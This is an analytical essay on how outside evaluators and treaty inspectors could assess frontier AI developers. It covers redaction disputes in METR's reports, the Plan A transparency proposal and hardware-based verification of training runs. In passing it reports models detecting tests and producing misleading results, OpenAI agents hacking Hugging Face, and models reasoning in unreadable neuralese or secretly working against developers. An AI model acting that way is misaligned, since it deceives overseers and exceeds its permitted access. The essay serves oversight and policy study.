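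The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make decisions, but it may arrive too late to help. The panel also finds that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped and that the institutions that could independently assess its abilities and risks are "embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models, so most governments have no domestic developer to ask.

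Even good access to a model may not solve the problem. The panel warns that leading models are getting better at detecting tests and producing misleading results. It also notes that developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. Restricting a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevents outside scientists from experimenting on it, so published research will tend to cover the most dangerous models least.

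The International AI Safety Report has similar limits. Bengio also chairs this report, and the AI Security Institute coordinated and published the interim edition in May 2024. The report summarises published science and sets out where experts disagree. The first full edition, from January 2025, states that AI companies know more about their systems than governments and independent researchers do. It adds that companies give both commercial and safety reasons for sharing little, especially before release.

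Either panel could ask the testing institutes for unpublished results. The institutes would probably insist on confidentiality, since they depend on companies' goodwill. The panel would then know more about the newest models, but it could no longer show readers all the evidence for its conclusions.

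## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both hosted embedded assessments by outside evaluators and negotiated with them over what could be made public. The evaluators could read internal records and question staff, so they saw far more confidential information than a government testing institute does. They handled much the same material as an international agency's inspectors would, though they were not working under a treaty.

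### From the first pilot to the publication dispute

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did most of this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first embedded assessment of an AI developer to March 2026. In that assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR published the results on 26 March.

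METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) followed in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. METR first wrote a private report for each company, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), lists negotiating the agreements among its services.

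After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another independent research group, investigated how the models had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune (2026).

In September the companies promised much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, and his company endorsed "editorial independence". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) dates the written version of OpenAI's promise to 22 September and notes that in it OpenAI also recognised a need to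 protect confidential information and intellectual property.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They asked for "full editorial control", openness about methods, findings and the terms of access, and freedom to report evaluators' disagreements with each other or with company staff.

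On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

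The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

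Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the six-member team's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require some redactions. The two reports are compatible, because a company can let an evaluator state any conclusion and still delete the evidence for it. The promises of editorial independence had not ruled this out.

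### What the companies removed

METR's reports show how the right to redact works in practice. An early example is *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which concerns OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The two latest reports, both from 5 November 2026, are on Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checks the company's published claims about AI that helps to develop AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's progress has become.

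| Report | Company that reviewed it | Redactions | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | OpenAI | A reference to an unpublished draft | The subject of the passage, OpenAI's reason, and that the conclusions had not changed |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company decided which of its non-public evidence to approve | The text notes every redaction that mattered to the conclusions |
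| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI | Some figures, part of an agent's name, and all but thirty direct quotations of the models' reasoning | The text notes the important redactions and marks each paraphrase |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | The text describes every redaction that mattered to the conclusions |
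| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The extent of the cuts, Anthropic's reason, and a table of what METR could and could not discuss |

Charnock and colleagues cite the March pilot, too, as an example of redacting sensitive information from a public report.

METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its risk thresholds. In its gpt-oss review, METR compared a published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. The cut was tiny and didn't protect a training method, but the public lost some evidence of how a company had acted on an evaluator's advice. METR did tell readers what kind of evidence was missing.

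The August investigation had broader terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the evaluators describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. The evaluators' private report quoted the models' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so the evaluators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Readers have to trust the evaluators' wording there, and the evaluators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant.

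Despite these cuts, the evaluators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including that about 700 of its agents took part in the attack. The pressure on tone is more worrying. OpenAI gave feedback beyond its redactions, and the evaluators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced their judgment when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

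*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was posted on LessWrong, an internet forum, where a commenter argued that it was not independent "in any sense". OpenAI could refuse future access or stop providing free use of its models if it disliked what the evaluators wrote. METR took no fee, but it estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits. The commenter goes too far, because a company with full control would probably have removed the most damaging findings. But the evaluators' own account supports part of the criticism, since they thought about future access even without a threat from OpenAI.

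OpenAI read METR and Redwood's report in advance and drew on their work for its own report, but neither group saw OpenAI's report before publication.

### A finding without most of its evidence

The acceleration assessment is the closest real case to the hypothetical developer who made two years of progress in one. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

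METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

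Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason because, if Anthropic has found a faster way to improve its models, a report explaining it could speed up every competitor while hardly making the public safer.

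The loss to readers was still large. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. An outsider can accept a clear test result on trust more easily than a disputed judgment, because other experts might have judged the same evidence differently. METR's table of missing evidence helps sceptics see which parts of the argument to treat with caution, but it is limited because METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

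The public could check a little more than the headline. When METR repeated the index calculation with models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Readers can weigh these explanations, but they have much less information to judge METR's guess that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR called that guess substantially uncertain.

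METR's other November report shows how an evaluator who has read the private version of a document can assess the public one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

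The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR could check the statement against the private report and point out these omissions without publishing the whole report. In the Salisbury poisoning case, only governments could make such a check. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but it also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion no company would have welcomed.

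### Why secrets and evidence overlap

Both companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters. The talks covered having company staff watch the evaluators work, and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The second measure could be mild or severe, depending on whether it applied to individuals or to whole organisations. A person who moves between two companies in the same month might accidentally reveal something. But few organisations can do this work, and by November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR had been forced to choose between them, one company would have lost an experienced evaluator, and nobody could have compared the two from the inside.

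Having company staff present could protect secrets but make employees less candid. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell evaluators things in informal conversation that they would not say through official channels, possibly including worries they have not raised with managers. Employees will be less likely to speak this openly with a colleague taking notes. Watching what evaluators do on company computers would discourage candour less than sitting in on their interviews.

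Other industries offer more precise safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues collect several:

- Evaluators can work on company computers, with access only to the systems their task requires.
- The company can screen notes before they leave the building, as some research centres do with health data.
- Evaluators can sit apart from teams whose work they are not assessing.
- Contracts can impose a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. American law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they supervised for one year.

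Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. That weakens the companies' case for controlling publication, because most of these rules prevent leaks without restricting what the report says. Evaluators also have their own procedures. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

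None of this helps when the evidence itself is what the company wants to keep secret. A person with knowledge of past assessments told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Anthropic lists training computation among the facts that are too commercially sensitive to publish. But anyone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research must first work out how much of the improvement came from using more computation, so METR studied that data. The comparison of saved copies in the opening example has the same problem.

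### Proposed rules for disclosure and redaction

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure. Applied to the virus-writing model, they would work roughly as follows.

| Level | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| No information about the review | Nothing, not even that evaluators had visited |
| A statement that the review occurred | Evaluators examined the company, with no result |
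| A summary report | The model can guide a novice, with a short account of the tests |
| A detailed report | The scope of the review, the findings and supporting evidence, the uncertainties, and any advice the company has not yet followed |

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would see each report first and have a "narrowly defined right" to redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control. The company could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, but it could cut material clearly outside the scope of the assessment, provided this did not hide a serious safety concern or undermine the conclusions.

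Evaluators would also have to flag material redactions, meaning those that affect the report's conclusions. This is the most useful of the rules, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a blacked-out page contains a list of employees or the only evidence for the main finding. A flag would show that a redaction matters without revealing the secret. It would also discourage companies from making such redactions, because everyone would know they had removed something important. METR's redaction summaries already work this way.

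Flags help readers less when a company redacts a great deal. Readers of the November assessment knew that its conclusions depended heavily on missing evidence, but they could not test METR's reasoning, which would take a second evaluator with the same access. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to embed several organisations, for the related reason that the public could then hear where qualified people disagree.

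Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish. They list it among the ways to reassure companies about legal and reputational risk, but leave it out of their recommendations. The clause might persuade a nervous company to host its first assessment. But the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to use it. If ten companies hosted assessments and the three with the worst results withdrew, the public would read seven fairly good reports and might conclude that the whole industry was safe.

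Publicly announcing the assessment at the start would remove most of this danger, because readers could see if the promised report never appeared. Combining an exit clause with the lowest level of disclosure would be the worst arrangement, since nobody outside would know that the assessment had taken place.

Courts may also order the release of evaluators' records. Charnock and colleagues note that an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators warn the company of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Without this protection, a company might fear evaluators' private notes more than anything they publish.

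Evaluators who cannot publish a serious finding can still report it to someone with authority. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists options ranging from a senior employee, through the company's board or another oversight body, to a government. Officials could therefore receive a warning about the virus-writing model with the decisive evidence included, while the public read a redacted version.

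### OpenAI's new terms and the White House audits

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers. In September, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called for assessments to be reported publicly, and Apollo will publish two reports.

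The redaction rule closely follows the one Charnock and colleagues propose. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule reduces the risk of publishing gossip or misunderstandings. But it also makes it harder to use a worried employee's account of something that left no written record. Apollo might have to ask OpenAI to confirm the account, and the request alone could help managers guess who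 had talked.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access, because OpenAI offers only "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September. Anthropic says the companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

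It is still unclear whether the companies will have to publish the results of these audits. Hiring an auditor does not commit a company to publishing the findings, and the agreements signed so far differ on this. Apollo's terms provide for public reports. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. An Accord that accepted either arrangement would guarantee the public very little information. The White House could resolve this by requiring companies to publish at least a summary that flags any material redactions.

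Who pays the evaluator also matters. In September Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is presumably one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic wants to approve for now, so Anthropic might both pay for a report and decide whether it is fit to publish. METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, so it is less exposed to financial pressure, though it still needs their permission to return.

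### Contracts and treaty rights

A company can end its contract with an evaluator or decline to sign another. Treaty inspectors do not need a new invitation for each visit. A state can still shut them out, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's experience in Iran shows, but doing so breaches its obligations, and other governments can act on that breach. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped inviting METR, the company would break a public promise but perhaps no binding obligation.

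Evaluators under contract have nevertheless told the public things that treaty inspectors usually cannot. METR published its assessment one week after its staff finished at Anthropic. METR named the company, gave a figure and said that the evidence was missing, even though Anthropic had broken no law by improving its models quickly. By contrast, nuclear and chemical inspectors normally keep their detailed findings about a site in good standing confidential.

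METR could do this partly because Anthropic wanted outsiders to believe its safety claims, and an evaluator that could publish nothing would not have helped with that. A company will accept such an arrangement only while it values credibility more than it fears the findings. A developer or government with a dangerous secret project would not invite METR in. An agency with treaty rights could inspect both, but its founding states would have less reason to let it speak freely, because they could not call off the inspections if they disliked the reports.

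Treaty staff also have better legal protection. Nuclear inspectors have immunity, whereas an American court could order an evaluator to hand over its notes. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspected states must consent to each nuclear inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI treaty might similarly let companies object to a particular inspector, such as one who had recently worked for a competitor.

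MIRI's draft could include, with almost no downside, a right that METR has in its contracts to tell readers when a redaction matters. Article XIII does not require any account of what a published report leaves out. If the agency had to flag material redactions, it could keep a training method confidential and still tell readers how much of its case they had to take on trust. Its inspectors would also be freer than METR to resist a company's suggestions about emphasis and tone, because the company would not decide whether they came back.

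## Two designs meant to avoid the conflict

METR and Anthropic had to bargain over redactions because METR had seen things its readers could not. Two kinds of proposal would avoid that situation. One would make almost all AI research public, leaving few secrets to protect. The other would let inspectors check whether a rule is being followed without learning the secrets.

### Plan A and total research transparency

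The main proposal for publishing everything comes from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, recommends a course of action called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The United States and China would regulate AI together, and each could check what the other was doing.

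The *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls its central mechanism total research transparency. Outsiders could see nearly everything that a company's researchers see, including code, designs and experiments. Under the plan, companies would still own their data centres but would do their research on special campuses, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that the computers logged all activity. The logs would go into separate databases.

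| Database | Contents | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), some training data and some settings | Nobody, including the company's researchers |
| Transparent internal | Code, prompts, the models' written reasoning and everything else | People on the campus, and anyone else on request |
| Transparent public | A record of everything that enters or leaves the campus | Everyone |

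Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte per second, which would make it harder to steal a model's weights. The limit would not be enough by itself, because a one-terabyte model could still be sent out in about twelve days (10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds). But the capacity would be auctioned and everything sent would be published, so a thief would have to outbid everyone else and send the data publicly.

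Customers would use different data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Lawfare that customers' conversations would be as private as they are today. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, disputes this. By its figures, companies' promises to keep no records could cover at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing worldwide, while up to 100 billion chips' worth, a million times as much, would carry no such promise. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share.

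In the virus-writing example, total transparency would soon settle the argument between the agency and the company, because anyone could buy computing time on the campus, test the saved copies of the model and see when the dangerous ability appeared. But prompts go into the database that the public can query, so someone would have to move the prompts that produced the virus instructions to the secret database. The proposal does not specify who would decide.

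### Why openness might make regulation possible

Plan A is most concerned about bad regulation. Governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous and which research to ban. If the research stayed secret, officials could consult few experts outside the companies they were regulating, whose employees have an obvious conflict of interest. Governments could show the evidence to rival companies, but the rivals would still be biased against industry-wide rules. If the evidence were public, academics could check it for mistakes, and a court could judge whether a regulator was treating one company more harshly than another.

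The authors also expect openness to make cheating harder. A company planning an illegal training run might outwit a few overworked auditors, but it could not predict every analysis the public might run on its logs.

Openness would also reduce the incentive to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor them, but a company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in neuralese, a form people cannot read. If competitors could copy the technique immediately, the company would have much less reason to develop it.

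Ajeya Cotra, who helped run METR's risk report on four AI companies, supports the argument from experience. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that each question METR sent the companies had to be obviously connected to the risk of AI escaping control. METR could ask about specific worries, such as neuralese, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. In a footnote, a friend compares this to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many points the group had not considered.

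Cotra nevertheless calls total transparency "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, which METR is trying to build, but warns that anything less than full openness will make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

### What companies would lose

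The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would not pay companies for their secrets. Companies could still sell access to their models, but competitors would have the same methods. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that the proposed policies would "dramatically cut" profits in the short run, but argues that the alternative is a race that would probably kill everyone, which would end profits too. A company that doubts this prediction has little reason to accept the loss, so some compensation would probably make the plan easier to adopt.

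Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that forced disclosure would weaken property rights and discourage companies from inventing better methods. The authors call the second effect "a feature, not a bug" because they want such inventions to come more slowly. Their answer is consistent for methods that make models more powerful, but companies would also have less reason to pay for methods that make models safer. Outside researchers might do enough safety work to make up for this, since they would have access to the latest models for the first time.

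The paper also acknowledges that a company that could not hide bad results might avoid research that could produce them, such as tests for misbehaviour. Public access to the models would help, because outsiders could run the tests the company had skipped.

### The spread of dangerous methods

Total transparency would almost immediately give everyone the hypothetical method that cut training costs tenfold. The authors estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under their plan, compared with 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary but could go home, and 14% if nobody could leave or send information out. If these numbers are right, ordinary secrecy protects much less than companies suppose. But the authors call the numbers very rough and say they are not security experts. The estimates also leave out how quickly a method would leak, and a two-year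 delay could matter a great deal.

Their main remedy is to prevent companies from developing dangerous methods. Regulators would then have to recognise the danger before an experiment showed everyone that the method worked.

States outside the agreement, and members that cheated, would get the methods without having to open their own laboratories, but they would still need chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the team thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team gave a secret project about a 10% chance of matching the best human experts before 2040 without being caught. The same person gave the agreement roughly a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then.

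The second estimate is more troubling for disclosure. If the agreement failed, Plan A would have governments destroy the data centres built under it so that a new race would start with less computing power, but nobody could take back the published methods.

Publishing the evidence would also leave open who decides what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American experts want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue by telephone until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an international agreement should offer a procedure other than threats. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present and invited readers to propose a better one. MIRI's draft is stronger here because it at least gives an Executive Council the power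 to decide.

The paper would accept a more limited version, which it calls filtered transparency. Researchers and auditors would work inside a secure site, and the public would receive partly redacted reports that both governments had approved. This would probably be easier to negotiate, but it would bring back the American and Chinese vetoes from MIRI's November draft and the kind of redactions that limit METR's reports.

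### Information barriers in nuclear disarmament

Nuclear arms control offers a way to check compliance with a rule while collecting almost no information. When a country agrees to destroy some of its warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it presents are real, but examining them closely could reveal how to build a warhead or where its weaknesses lie. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the ideal check as one that clears every real warhead and reveals only whether an object is genuine or a hoax.

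Equipment called an information barrier comes close to this. A detector measures radiation from the object, and a sealed computer compares the reading with the expected one. The inspectors see a green or red light but never the reading. However, both sides have to trust the equipment. The country being inspected may fear that the computer secretly stores the reading, and the inspectors may fear that someone has rigged the light.

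*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way round the first fear, in which the equipment never measures the secret at all. The approach borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020) explains a version that uses film:

1. The inspectors choose a warhead they have good reason to believe is real, which serves as the template.
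2. The country prepares two films in sealed boxes, each already exposed with the negative image of the template.
3. The inspectors decide at random which film goes behind the template and which goes behind the object they are checking.
4. Radiation passes through both objects and adds a positive image to each film. If the objects match, the positive cancels the negative and both films come out flat grey.

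A cheating country could prepare one film to match a fake, but the fake would pass only if the inspectors happened to put that film behind it. The chance of that is ½ in one round and (½)ⁿ in *n* rounds, so a fake would pass ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts. The inspectors would learn nothing about a real warhead's design, because the film would turn out the same flat grey whatever the design.

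The method depends on having a genuine template. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles to deter attack needs real warheads on them. Researchers are still improving the technology. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) builds on a system that puts a mask of unknown composition in the beam to scramble the measurement, and mentions related work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy.

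### Checking AI training without seeing the code

Several proposals would do something similar for AI. One uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change it. The chip could compute a hash of a model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how matching hashes could prove that a developer trained, tested and released the same model. Inspectors could also have the equipment repeat parts of the training and compare the result with the original, without seeing the weights.

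Other proposals put devices on the cables between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so Kokotajlo suggests limiting those connections in data centres that serve customers. Inspectors could then confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that a centre was very inefficient for training.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle do the same job with mathematics alone. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that in early 2025 the leading kind still needed an enormous amount of extra computation and did not hide a model's architecture, or basic design, which can itself be an industrial secret.

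None of this was ready for a treaty in the summer of 2026. A year earlier, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had estimated that the hash check was one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. In July 2026 Alexander wrote that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take another one to two years. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of the first hardware at several billion dollars, plus an extra 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre. It also lists tools for private auditing among the things engineers still need to build. In August, IFP, an American think tank, was still urging the American and Chinese governments to prepare verification measures. The cost is small compared with what companies spend on chips, so engineering and political will are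 the larger obstacles.

### A training run below 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose the technology works, and a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's September draft would. A developer trains a model on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for ten days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and ten days is 864,000 seconds:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 864,000 = 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP

A sealed monitor could use the number of chips, their type and the time elapsed to establish that the chips could not have reached the limit, even at full speed. It could do this without the training code, and would report only "below the limit".

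The monitor would have to rule out two tricks. An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise numbers, which would raise the maximum to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The monitor would therefore also need to record the type of arithmetic or count the operations directly. The developer might also have started from a model it had partly trained elsewhere. Hashes could expose this if the monitor recorded them at the start of the run as well as the end. If the run passes these checks too, each party would know the following.

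| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | The declared run was legal, and which finished model came from it | What the model can do, and how the developer trained it |
| Rival states | The run was legal, if they trust the monitor | Whether the model is better than their own or threatens them |
| The public | The agency says that the run was legal | What the model can do, and whether the monitor worked properly |

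None of them could tell from this result whether the developer had secretly done another run. They would need a count of the world's chips for that.

The result would also be the same for two very different models, one trained with ordinary methods and the other with the tenfold improvement. Both would pass, but the second would match an older model that needed 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. An agency that saw only the word "below" would not notice that its limit no longer worked. It would also miss the virus-writing model, because a model's skill in biology depends on its data and training method as well as the amount of computation.

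A better use of the technology would be to seal the capability test itself. The agency would put in its questions, the developer would put in its model, and only the score would come out. This would keep the weights secret from the agency and the hazardous questions secret from the developer, and a hash would show that the tested model was the one on sale. The agency could publish the score, which would be a real review finding, without revealing a training method.

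But a sealed test covers only what someone thought to include. Warhead inspectors can compare an object with a genuine warhead, but nobody has a template for a dangerous ability that has not appeared before. To find one, evaluators need to explore, follow up odd results and ask the open questions that METR could not ask. And if the developer called a bad score a fluke, the agency would again need to compare saved copies, which reveals the training method.

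Someone would also have to decide whether to release the score. A company that makes DNA to order needs to know what the model can do in order to improve its screening, and knowing only that the training run was legal would not be enough. Even a treaty with perfect monitors would therefore need a rule on who may publish information about the model's capabilities.
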